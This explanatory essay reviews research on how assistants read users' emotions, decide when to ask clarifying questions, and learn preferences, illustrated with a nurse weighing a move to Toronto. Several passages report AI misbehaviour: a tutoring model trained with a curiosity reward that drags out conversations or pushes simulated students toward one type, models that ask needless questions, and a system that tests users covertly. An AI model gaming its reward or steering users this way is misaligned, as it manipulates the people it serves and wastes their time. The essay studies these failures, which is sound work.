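Whether an emotion label is correct depends on whether it is supposed to describe what the writer felt, what the writer meant to express or what a reader perceives. A program can get one of these right and the others wrong. If it labels the nurse's remark about her mother as neutral, for example, she may have felt frightened as she typed but meant to sound as if she were coping. A close friend would probably see worry in the message, while a stranger might only see someone in a hurry.

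Most datasets record the emotions that readers perceive in a text, because strangers' impressions are easy to collect. GoEmotions, the Reddit dataset behind many emotion classifiers, is one example. A program that scores well on such a dataset can predict which emotions strangers will see in a text, but to work out what matters to a user, an assistant needs to know what the user felt.

### When authors label their own posts

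Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 posts that 123 American social media users had written in the past year. More than half of the posts included images. The users ticked every emotion they believed each of their posts expressed, choosing from the 27 in GoEmotions plus neutral. Six strangers then labelled each post from a screenshot. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed from the writer on at least two of these. Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, labelled the same screenshots.

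Kappa between the authors' labels and the majority vote of the strangers or models ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. Li and colleagues also calculated F1 for each emotion. Suppose the authors ticked relief on 10 posts and a model ticked it on 15, including 5 of the authors' 10. The model's precision is 5/15 and its recall is 5/10, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.33 \times 0.50}{0.33 + 0.50} = 0.40$$

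Across all the emotions, the models also averaged 0.40, compared with 0.32 for strangers who resembled the author and 0.28 for those who didn't. The models did better because they found more of the emotions the authors had ticked. Their recall was 0.50, versus 0.29 for the similar strangers and 0.24 for the others. Their precision, 0.38, was no higher than that of the similar strangers. The models' majority vote was neutral, meaning no emotion, for 0.1% of posts, whereas the authors chose neutral for 6.3%.

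All the labellers scored low on realization, relief and neutral. Relief is hard to recognise without knowing what the writer had been dreading. Anger, love and sadness were easier, and the similar strangers did at least as well as the models on grief and sadness. Telling the models the author's age group, gender and race made a statistically detectable difference, but the median F1 per post stayed at 0.4. Merging the 28 labels into seven broad groups raised the models' average only to 0.54, which means many of the errors went beyond confusing similar emotions such as joy and excitement.

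Readers identified emotions best when authors used words such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on a post that introduced a pet dove by name and species. Its author had labelled it with love, excitement and optimism. Some authors also labelled posts full of emotional language as neutral.

Li and colleagues present their results as evidence about authors' private states, but they asked which emotions a post expressed, not what its author had felt. The posts were also between a day and a year old, and people judging what their own old posts express do so partly as readers. Strangers may therefore be even worse at recognising what authors felt than these figures suggest.

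*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared speakers' ratings of their own emotions with observers' ratings in two collections of recorded speech. It measured agreement with a statistic like correlation that also penalises consistently rating too high or too low. Agreement on valence was 0.30 in the collection where speakers rated their feelings right after a monologue, and 0.78 in the one where they rated themselves after watching their recordings. Some of the difference may be because the second collection used acted conversations.

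### Emotion words and reported feelings

Psychologists study felt emotion more directly by asking people how they feel several times a day and comparing the answers with what those people wrote or said at about the same time. Many such studies count positive and negative words, using lists like those researchers have made for values.

In four studies, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) counted the emotion words in young adults' Facebook posts (*Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into ...?*). The counts neither predicted how the writers felt nor followed from it. However, human judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were did predict the writers' feelings, so the posts contained information about feelings that the word counts missed.

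Sun and colleagues (2020), in *The Language of Well-Being*, found much the same in speech. For a week, 185 students wore a device that recorded short samples of their conversations. The emotion words they used had no significant relation to the feelings they reported. Listeners' ratings tracked changes in positive emotion fairly well (0.37 on a scale like a correlation's) and changes in negative emotion less well (0.16). The number of words people spoke was also a better guide to positive emotion (0.20) than their emotion words. One weakness of counting emotion words is that the "great" in "a great amount" counts as a happy word. The listeners could also hear tone of voice, which an assistant can't do when it reads typed messages.

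Word counts do better when people describe their inner lives. *The words of our inner worlds*, a 2026 study of mind-wandering and dreams, found that the emotion words in people's reports were related to their own ratings of how they felt. For *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, Koch, Harari and colleagues (2026) asked 934 young adults to record short descriptions of their situation, thoughts and feelings. Across 12,285 recordings, predictions from word counts correlated with reported contentment at 0.33, sadness at 0.22 and arousal at 0.29. Predictions from a small language model's representation of the same words reached 0.36, 0.23 and 0.32.

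The language model's small advantage grew when the researchers hid explicit emotion words such as "happy" and "angry". Word counts then lost 0.05 to 0.07, while the language model lost 0.02 to 0.04. This matters for an assistant because few people begin by describing their mood when they ask for help with a cover letter. Koch and colleagues also found that words such as "hope" and "wish" went with slightly lower contentment. The nurse's letters to Toronto probably use such words often, for reasons unrelated to how content she is.

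### Recent models and people's own ratings

Several 2026 studies compared language models' estimates of people's emotions with those people's own ratings. *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested the setting closest to a real assistant. For two weeks, 19 people told a companion agent about events in their day and rated their own valence, arousal and sense of control from 1 to 9. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the same ratings from the text, a personal profile and notes from earlier sessions. Over 1,093 sessions, its valence estimates were off by 1.2 points on average.

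The studies used different kinds of text and somewhat different measures of agreement, so only large differences between them mean much:

| Study | Text | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues | Everyday events told to a companion agent | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Hryhoryeva and colleagues | Answers to "How are you feeling?" | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| El-Tawil and colleagues | Transcribed monologues, read by gpt-oss-20B | 0.34 | 0.04 |

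The correlation of 0.68 for valence is much higher than the 0.32 that Quan and colleagues got by counting words from a standard emotion list in the same accounts. Claude reached 0.64 without the study's step-by-step appraisal instructions, so most of the gain came from the model's ability to read context.

Arousal is harder to infer. The best result in the table came from Hryhoryeva and colleagues, whose system performed well on arousal mainly for people whose earlier ratings it had seen. Eight participants in the companion study said the agent misjudged how strong their feelings were, and one pointed out that venting is different from being angry. An assistant that can't tell the two apart would probably overestimate how much the nurse's flatmate upsets her.

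In the monologue study, El-Tawil and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B score how personally significant each monologue was to the speaker. The model's agreement with the speaker on valence was near zero for the least significant monologues and 0.8 for the most significant. Feelings about what matters most may therefore be the easiest to read, provided people talk about them, but the nurse used only three words about her mother. However, the model may have given its highest scores to monologues that stated feelings outright.

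Participants in the companion study rated the agent's understanding at 5.45 out of 7 on average, but their ratings had little to do with how accurate its estimates were. They never saw those estimates, and felt understood when the agent clarified their situation and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice. If the nurse thanks an assistant for understanding her, she may be responding to its manner.

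High scores on emotional-intelligence tests don't show how accurately models read emotion in conversation either. In 2025, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave six language models five such tests, and the models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people. A typical question describes a situation and asks what the person in it probably feels, or what response would help most. A high score therefore reflects broad knowledge of how people usually react to events. Almost any current model could describe how a nurse might feel about moving abroad while her mother is ill. The tests don't measure whether it could work out how a particular nurse feels when she has left out most of the situation and may not react the way most people would.

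### What the debate about faces implies for text

Adding a camera might not help much. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of reading the emotions of 20 people as they talked with a robot. Judged against the emotions people reported, GPT-4 was right 45% of the time using only their words. A face-reading program was right 23.8% of the time, and guessing would have been right 16.7% of the time. The program often mistook attentive people's serious expressions for disgust.

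*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, reviewed research on faces. It concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but often don't, and that they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. The patterns also vary between cultures and situations, so a scowl alone is weak evidence of anger.

Alan Cowen and colleagues replied in *Mapping the Passions* (2019) that the debate had focused too narrowly on six emotions, each with one standard facial pose. They argued that people convey many more emotions through combinations of face, voice and posture. In 2021 Cowen and other colleagues used a program to analyse six million videos from 144 countries, and found that 16 kinds of facial expression occur in similar contexts around the world. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary.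 But the program had learned from people's judgments of expressions, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt.

Barrett's evidence concerns faces, so it can't show how well text reveals emotion, but her questions still apply. An assistant needs to know how often annoyed people write curt messages, and how often people write them for other reasons. Text has one clear advantage over faces, which is that a writer can name a feeling and explain it, though writers can also easily leave a feeling out.

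### Errors particular to chat with an assistant

Most messages to an assistant are requests, which may show little feeling. *CLiVR* (2025) describes a training system in which people talk to simulated patients. Each of seven models labelled between 82% and 93% of the users' 427 remarks as neutral. Nobody asked the users how they felt, so it isn't clear how many of these labels were wrong. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants in customer-service chats labelled their own messages. They sometimes reported annoyance where outside readers saw a neutral message, or reported feeling neutral where readers saw desire. In the robot study, GPT-4 also missed seven of nine cases of calmness and seven of eight cases of attention. Both states are probably common in people who are getting on with a task.

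Sarcasm adds another ambiguity. Li and colleagues give the example "I love morning classes", which could express joy or annoyance. If the nurse writes "lovely, another night shift", her earlier complaints should help an assistant interpret it, but a program that reads each message separately couldn't use them.

People also ask assistants to help with words that don't report their own feelings, such as the nurse's application letters. If she rehearses an argument with the assistant playing her flatmate, some of her anger is performed. Dragut and colleagues found a related problem with stories. When people used words like "scared" while telling an old story, GPT-4 tended to conclude that they felt bad now, even if they ended the conversation at ease. An assistant should at least separate a draft from the message around it. The nurse's request to "make this sound less desperate" may reveal more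 about how she feels than the whole letter does.

Someone writing in a second language may leave out softening phrases or choose a stronger word than they intended, and a model could mistake either for irritation. Culture matters too. The strangers in Li and colleagues' study read posts better when they resembled the writer, even though all the writers lived in the United States. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025) tested emotion detection in more than 30 languages, but it scored programs against human annotators' judgments, so a good score doesn't show how well a program can tell what the writers feel.

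The assistant's last reply can also change the feeling it is trying to read. In the companion study, people who began a session in a bad mood rated their valence 1.3 points higher after the conversation. Some of that rise is probably ordinary recovery, but the study had no comparison group to measure how much. In the robot study, the robot tried to evoke happiness in all 20 second conversations, and 12 people reported happiness afterwards. If the nurse sounds cheerful about Toronto just after the assistant has praised her letter, her cheerfulness may have more to do with the praise than with the city.

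Users also adapt how they write. Participants in the companion study wrote about 3% less each day. One began to soften her wording because the agent took her emotions as "way too extreme", and another learned to state how strong a feeling was. The same word may therefore signal a different strength of feeling in the nurse's third week than in her first.

### Errors that more messages cannot fix

Some errors shrink as an assistant reads more. It may take one message too seriously and another too lightly, and over a month such mistakes largely cancel out. A consistent error does not. If the assistant always misreads a person by an amount $b$, and its other errors are independent and vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical error in its average over $n$ messages is

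$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 1$ and $\sigma = 1.5$, the typical error is 1.8 points after one message, 1.1 after nine, and still just over 1 after a hundred.

A participant in the data used by Hryhoryeva and colleagues may be an example of a consistent error. This person wrote two lists of words such as "happy" and "excited" but rated their own valence as neutral both times. A model that wasn't given the person's earlier ratings predicted the highest possible valence for both lists, while one that was given them predicted neutral. The person may use cheerful words for ordinary days. They may also have ticked the same answer each time without much thought, a problem the researchers noticed elsewhere in the data. In that case, the first model could have been closer to the truth.

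For emotional salience, a consistent error is harmless if it applies equally to every topic. If the nurse understates all her feelings by one point, the assistant will underestimate how much her mother and her flatmate affect her, but it will still rank them correctly. The ranking can go wrong when she understates some feelings more than others. If she is frank about the dishes but guarded about her mother, every new message could make the assistant more confident in the wrong order.

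More data can make a false conclusion look well supported. Kross and colleagues simulated collecting many more observations of emotion words and reported feelings. Statistically significant relationships appeared, but in three of the six simulated models, the relationship ran opposite to the direction theory predicts.

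## When should an assistant ask instead of relying on its inference?

Asking the nurse a question might correct the assistant's mistaken inferences about her when more messages can't. But a question takes up her time, and she may not know the answer or may give the one the wording seems to suggest. A designer therefore has to decide which questions the assistant should ask and when the answer is worth the interruption.

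### Asking why until a preference leads to a value

Market researchers have long used an interview technique called laddering. It rests on means-end chain theory, which holds that people choose things for their consequences and want those consequences because of their values. The interviewer starts from a choice and keeps asking why it matters. The nurse might say that she wants to go to Toronto to get out of the flat, where she can't sleep. Asked why sleep matters, she might say that she is afraid of making a mistake on the ward. Her answers lead to the welfare of her patients, which the assistant would probably not have guessed from complaints about dishes.

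In *Effectiveness of Conversational Robots Capable of Estimating and Modeling User Values*, Sakamoto, Uchida and Ishiguro (2025) of Osaka University gave a humanlike robot a short version of the laddering technique. The robot asks people about their hobbies, but asks only once why they like each one. GPT-4 infers the rest, turning each reason into percentages for Schwartz's original ten values. Four hobbies are little evidence, so GPT-4 also guesses other likes and dislikes, up to 30 in all, with a reason for each. The robot then tells the person which values it has inferred and asks whether it is right.

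Thirty-five people, aged 21 on average, each talked to three versions of the robot. One described the values it had estimated, one described values picked at random, and one talked only about hobbies. People agreed with 78% of the estimated values and 61% of the random ones, so a "yes" was only about 1.3 times as likely after a real estimate. Sakamoto and colleagues included the random version partly to check for the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept vague descriptions as personally accurate. In their sample dialogue, a user dislikes dancing because they are bad at physical activity. The robot infers that the user values thinking and acting independently, and the user agrees.

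Participants rated the robot as more intelligent when it used its estimates, and said they had gained more insight into their own values. They did not find the conversation any better. The study measured insight with one question, so its results don't show whether participants learned something about themselves or the robot persuaded them.

### Letting a model put the questions

A language model can also make up its own questions during a conversation. In an early test of this approach, which they called GATE, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes. Depending on the group, the model asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for people to judge. It then predicted their answers to new cases about which articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is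 acceptable, and which email addresses a website should allow. Other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences or, for the articles, labelled existing examples. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each method and topic.

The model's questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three topics, although the difference on moral reasoning was not statistically significant. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding. Some paragraphs misstated their writers' preferences. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. It may therefore work better to ask the nurse what she would do about a particular job offer than to ask her for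 a general rule about her priorities. The "moral graph", a method for reconciling different people's values, also starts with a chatbot interview about particular situations.

In *AI Alignment Dialogues*, Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) propose that when a mismatch appears, an agent should discuss it with its user. The mismatch can be between the help and what the user needs, between the agent's picture of the user and the user's own, or between what the user does and what they want to do. Behavioural data can't reveal the last kind. If the nurse means to ring home every Sunday but keeps falling asleep, an assistant that sees only her call log might infer that she doesn't care much about ringing home, which she could correct in a sentence. The proposal is mainly conceptual, though the researchers developed it further with focus groups.

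Developers can also train an assistant to be curious. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained a model to teach simulated students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. After each turn, another model estimated the probability $p_t(u^*)$ that the student belonged to their true type $u^*$. The teacher's extra reward was the improvement:

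$$r_t = p_{t+1}(u^*) - p_t(u^*)$$

The teacher gets a reward of 0.4 for a question that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9. Over a conversation, these rewards add up to the final probability minus the first, so the teacher gains nothing from extra turns once it knows the student. When the researchers instead rewarded accuracy at every turn, the teacher learned to drag out conversations. Training with the improvement reward beat ordinary training in 75% of comparisons of how well the teaching suited the student, but in only 40% of comparisons of overall conversation quality. A variant that used the logarithm of the probability won 74% and 57.5% of these comparisons, respectively. Another language model judged all the comparisons, and the students were simulated.

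An assistant can probe what a user needs without asking a question. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps several guesses about what a distressed user needs. It simulates how the user would react to each possible reply under each guess, and scores a reply higher if those reactions would differ. If the nurse might want either practical advice or sympathy, her reaction to a remark about how much she is dealing with could show which. This is less tiring for her than an interview, but she could not opt out, because she would not know that the remark was also a test.

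### Choosing the most informative question

Expected information gain is a standard way to choose among questions. Suppose the assistant is uncertain about $z$, such as the nurse's main reason for wanting Toronto. Entropy $H$ measures that uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The expected gain from question $q$ is the present entropy minus the average entropy after each possible answer $a$:

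$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(z) - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,H(z \mid q, a)$$

Say the assistant thinks ambition and independence are equally likely, so its uncertainty is one bit, and it is considering two questions:

| Question | Chance of "yes" if ambition | Chance of "yes" if independence | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you take a senior post at your present hospital? | 90% | 20% | 0.40 bits |
| Does this job matter to you? | 95% | 85% | 0.02 bits |

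There is a 55% chance that she would say yes to the question about the senior post. A yes would raise the probability of ambition to 82%, leaving 0.68 bits of uncertainty, and a no would lower it to 11%, leaving 0.50 bits. The average remaining uncertainty, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 0.60 bits, so asking would reduce uncertainty by an expected 0.40 bits. The question about whether the job matters sounds more personal, but she would probably say yes either way.

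Other researchers have adapted the measure. *GUIDE* (2026) uses it to compare kinds of question, such as a choice between two options and a request for a general rule. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) accounts for the chance that the person answers. If a question about the nurse's mother would yield 0.6 bits but the nurse would answer only one time in three, its expected yield is about 0.2 bits, half that of the question about the senior post.

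An assistant can learn more from each answer a user gives if it knows which preferences tend to go together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CAPE that learns these patterns from other people's complete preference profiles. CAPE then asks a new user up to five questions about how they like responses written, such as whether they want humour or formal definitions. On a scale where 0 is a generic response and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences, CAPE averaged 80.8. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions averaged 68.5, partly because it asked nearly everyone the same questions.

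However, a system that asked nothing and assumed everyone had average preferences scored about 75.5, so five well-chosen questions added only about five points. Choosing them adaptively instead of at random saved about one question. The users were simulated, and tastes in prose are less personal than values. Bose and colleagues also cite an evaluation of leading models in which 29% of attempts to ask about preferences led to answers that fit the user worse than generic ones.

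Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) studied values in *VISTA* using World Values Survey answers from 5,652 people in the United States and Britain. Their method picks the question that should best predict a person's answers to the others. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to improve those predictions by less than a set fraction of the improvement expected from the first. On average, it asked 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the improvement that came from using all of a person's answers, while a standard adaptive test kept at most 42%. A few questions were enough partly because people's answers about religion, politics and trust are closely related. The few questions needed to identify the nurse's broad views on those subjects might not show whether she wants to be near her mother.

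### When a question is worth its cost

A question can be very informative and still not worth asking. Suppose the hospital in Toronto offers the nurse a start date in March and her agent can accept by email. The agent is 60% confident that she would want it to. Accepting if she does is worth 10. Accepting if she doesn't costs 20, because she would have to back out of a commitment or leave her mother at a bad time. Asking her costs 1 in time and attention. The expected values are

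$$\text{act: } 0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2 \qquad \text{ask: } 10 - 1 = 9$$

The agent should ask. In general, if acting rightly is worth $G$, acting wrongly costs $L$ and asking costs $c$, then acting without asking pays only when the agent's confidence $p$ satisfies

$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{G + L}$$

Here the threshold is $1 - 1/30$, or about 97%. For a choice between two ways to open the email, where the right one scores 1 and the wrong one scores $-1$, the threshold is 50%, so the agent should pick whichever is more likely to be right.

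The calculation assumes that she knows what she wants and will say so. If her answer would be right only 90% of the time, asking is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 - 1 = 6$, and the threshold drops to about 87%. The agent therefore gains less by asking her when she is less likely to know what she wants. This doesn't entitle it to decide for her, because the calculation leaves out the value to her of making the decision herself, which is probably large for a move to another country.

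Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this reasoning into a general method. An agent's current position is worth $V(b)$, the expected value of its best action given its beliefs $b$. For each question, the agent imagines the possible answers $y$, updates its beliefs to $b_y$, and calculates

$$\text{net value}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\,V(b_y) - V(b) - c$$

Under one method, an assistant asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a net value above zero. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, this method did as well as or better than the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The usual alternative, asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed level, needs a new level for every task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026)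 uses nearly the same rule. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) applies the idea to people, comparing asking a clarifying question to a scientist deciding whether an experiment is worth running.

This approach also shows that uncertainty alone is no reason to ask. If the agent can't tell whether the nurse puts family or career first, but she would want a later start date either way, it can request one without asking her. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise such cases, using 4,320 puzzles about scheduling, choosing apartments and similar decisions. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time, but 303 of its 321 errors came in cases where it already had enough information to act. The same was true of 468 of Claude 5 Sonnet's 551 errors. In a related set of puzzles, spelling out what each kind of response had to contain raised the share of matched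 pairs that GPT-6 Astra got entirely right from 77% to 98%, so much of the unnecessary asking may come from unclear instructions. However, the puzzles had exact solutions, unlike questions about what a person wants.

### Can the agent trust its own confidence?

The rule works well only if the agent's probability estimate is accurate. Suppose the agent is right only 75% of the time when it reports 97% confidence. Accepting the March date would then be worth 2.5 on average, compared with 9 for asking, but the agent would not ask, based on its 97% estimate.

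On factual questions, the best models' stated confidence matches their accuracy fairly well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. It graded them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, and a human tester scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

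Inferences about people may be harder. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. An agent that asked the user whenever its confidence was below 80% would probably have asked unnecessarily if built on Claude Fable 5 and acted on wrong guesses if built on DeepSeek V4. Five of the six models were not right more often when they were more confident. Lee used only three texts, chosen because they defy stereotypes about age, so the result shows that confidence can be this misleading but not how often it is. The model in the month-long chat study was similarly overconfident about the woman it thought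 feared being shamed.

Models are sometimes overconfident because they are judging their own work. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical ones that appeared to come from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced this overconfidence without retraining. An agent could do the same with its guesses about the nurse.

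The method of Dong and colleagues has the same difficulty, because it also gets its beliefs by asking a model to state probabilities. A sounder approach is to check how often the agent's recorded predictions come true at each level of confidence, but one user supplies too little data for this. An agent that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting 20 predictions in a row right, so a perfect run of that length would not establish that it is right 97% of the time. A company could pool predictions across users, but a confidence level that is accurate on average can still be too high for unusual users. For now, a stated confidence of 97% about someone's values is not a good enough reason for a commitment that is hard to undo.

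### The case against asking

Questions tire people, and Xu and colleagues cite evidence that respondents to long surveys answer with less and less care, so the twentieth answer may be less useful than the fifth. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older experiments in which the outcome of a task depended on when an interruption came. If a message reaches the nurse as she falls asleep after a night shift, $c$ is far higher than 1. An agent can address these problems by saving small questions for a conversation she starts, asking only those that could change what it does, and raising $c$ when she is likely to be asleep.

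Questions can also lead people, as the Osaka control with random values showed. "You value your independence, don't you?" encourages people to agree. An assistant would do better to ask the nurse which of two concrete offers she would take, and to make both equally easy to choose. Developers could repeat the Osaka control on a small scale by testing how often users agree with statements the system has no reason to believe.

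The most serious objection to asking is that a question can create the preference it seems to uncover. Paul Slovic and other psychologists have argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever the question brings to mind. In a crude artificial example from the curiosity experiments, Wan and colleagues rewarded the teacher for becoming certain about the student, even when it was wrong. The teacher then pushed students toward one type, insisting on hands-on activities even after a student had asked for stories. An assistant with the same incentive might talk the nurse into being the ambitious person its profile describes.

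There is some evidence that questioning people doesn't change their judgments much. Li and colleagues compared the final judgments of people whom GATE had questioned with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and found no difference in the share of each group that said yes to each test case. But the shares could stay the same if questioning made some people stricter about stealing bread and others more lenient. The questioning also lasted only five minutes, so the result may not hold for months of use.

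An assistant that never asks also imposes preferences. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) analyses this with a simple mathematical model. Suppose 80% of users belong to a majority and 20% to a minority with opposite tastes on ten features of, say, a travel plan, and each person departs from their group's taste on any one feature 10% of the time. An assistant that asks nothing will guess the majority's tastes. It gets 9 features right for a typical majority user and 1 for a typical minority user, an average of 7.4 across all users.

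Now the assistant can ask about one feature, but asking subtracts as much benefit as getting one feature right adds. The answer usually shows which group the user belongs to. The expected benefit becomes 7.38 for everyone, up from 1 for the minority user and down from 9 for the majority user. Because the average hardly changes, a company that measured only average satisfaction would see no reason to ask. If most young nurses who apply abroad are eager to leave home, a nurse who is torn about leaving has the most to gain from being asked.

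Some constructed preferences are also worth having. The nurse may not have worked out how she would feel about being in Toronto if her mother got worse until someone asks her, and thinking it through might change her mind for good reasons. That change would be a problem only if the assistant had steered her toward an answer. A designer can lower the risk of steering by making sure the assistant gains nothing from one answer over another.

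### Showing the inference and letting the user change it

Between asking and acting silently, an agent can say what it has assumed and give the user a chance to object. It might tell the nurse: "I'll accept the March date tomorrow evening unless you'd rather I didn't. You said you can't take another month in the flat." Suppose this costs 0.2, and that she would notice and correct four mistakes out of five. With confidence $p$, the value is

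$$10p + (1-p)(0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20) - 0.2 = 3.8 + 6p$$

At 90% confidence, acting with notice comes to 9.2, compared with 9 for asking and 7 for acting without notice. Acting with notice is the best option between about 87% and 99% confidence. If she would catch only half the mistakes, that range shrinks to between about 95% and 99%. This lower catch rate may be more realistic, because people tend to accept fluent explanations of themselves and a tired person may not open the message. At 60% confidence, asking is better under either assumption about how many mistakes she would catch.

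The same approach works for a stored profile. Each line could link to the dated messages behind it, so that the nurse can see that "ambitious" is based on four application letters. She also needs separate ways to mark a line as wrong or private. If "mother's illness affects her plans" is wrong, the assistant should keep the correction and use it. If it is true but she doesn't want it stored, the assistant has to delete it and avoid inferring it again from old messages. A note saying "do not record the mother's illness" would itself record the illness. A broader instruction, such as to keep nothing about her family, reveals less but also prevents some useful help.

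Claude and ChatGPT both keep a memory summary that users can edit, and both offer chats that stay out of memory. These controls leave most of the work to users, who have to look for mistakes before they do any harm. If an assistant mentioned an inference when it was about to act on it, the user would only have to check that inference instead of the whole summary.

Some profiles can't be edited in this way. VISTA stores a person's values as 32 numbers that adjust a model's internal activity, and nobody could look at one of those numbers and correct it. Xu and colleagues did find that the main direction of adjustment corresponds to a readable scale of values, and new people's positions on that scale correlated with their own answers at 0.73. But VISTA predicted people's answers to the World Values Survey only 2.6 percentage points better than a model that had their other answers in its prompt,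 and on a second survey the two were about equal. That seems a small gain for giving up a profile the nurse can read.

### Consent and law

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data come from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 therefore exclude inferences from the content of a text but include inferences from how a person types. An assistant that infers worry from the words "but anyway" is not an emotion recognition system under the Act, though it probably is one if it infers worry from the nurse's voice.

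The difference matters most at work, because the Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't mention biometric data, but in its guidelines, the Commission interprets it as covering only systems that use such data. On that reading, the ban would stop the nurse's hospital from using software to detect irritation in staff members' voices, but not in their emails. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the ban more broadly. The Act's separate ban on harmful manipulation also applies to text.

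Data protection law covers much more of what an assistant infers. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that personal data include opinions and assessments about a person, which would cover a value profile. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data revealing political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health or sexual orientation. In 2022 the court held that this protection extends to information that indirectly reveals such a trait, such as a partner's name, which could reveal a person's sexual orientation. The note "prays before night shifts" reveals a religious belief, though a high score for tradition may not do so by itself.

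A company usually needs explicit consent to process such data, and consent must be specific and informed. A general agreement to "personalisation" at sign-up is a weak basis for processing a conclusion drawn later. The nurse also can't consent to the processing of her mother's health data, and her mother may never have used the assistant. The GDPR gives people rights to see, correct and erase their data, but it isn't settled how the right to correction applies to an inference that is a matter of judgment.

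Rules on companion chatbots, by contrast, require providers to notice distress. Since November 2025, New York has required these services to make reasonable efforts to detect and address users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A California law in force since 1 January 2026 requires a protocol that includes referring users who express such thoughts to crisis services. Both laws concern what users express and don't require providers to continuously estimate users' moods. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would also require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and to intervene when either becomes extreme.

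## How can emotional salience feed preference learning?

Preference learning means adjusting a model, or its picture of a user, based on evidence of what a person prefers. That evidence is usually a choice, such as which of two replies they picked or which flight they booked. Feelings could add to that evidence, because two people can make the same choice and feel very differently about it afterwards.

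### Why choices alone are not enough

For example, the nurse's missed Sunday calls to her mother would look the same in her call log whether she didn't care about calling or kept falling asleep.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They split a person into a reward function $R$, which scores how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases, bad habits and lapses. An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi$ and looks for a pair that would produce it:

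$$p(R) = \pi$$

The argument has four steps:

1. Any reward function fits. Take one on which the nurse wants never to speak to her mother again. Some planner ignores what it is given and always produces the nurse's actual behaviour, so the pair explains everything she does.
2. Watching her for longer doesn't help. The proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation.
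3. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Every pair that fits can generate her behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Some absurd pairs are almost exactly that simple. On one of them she wants nothing and just acts as she does, and on another she always does precisely what she wants most.
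4. Simplicity can't even show whether she wants something or wants to avoid it. Take the true explanation, reverse every want, and have the planner reverse them back. The behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer.

The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. The point about reversed wants doesn't depend on this conjecture.

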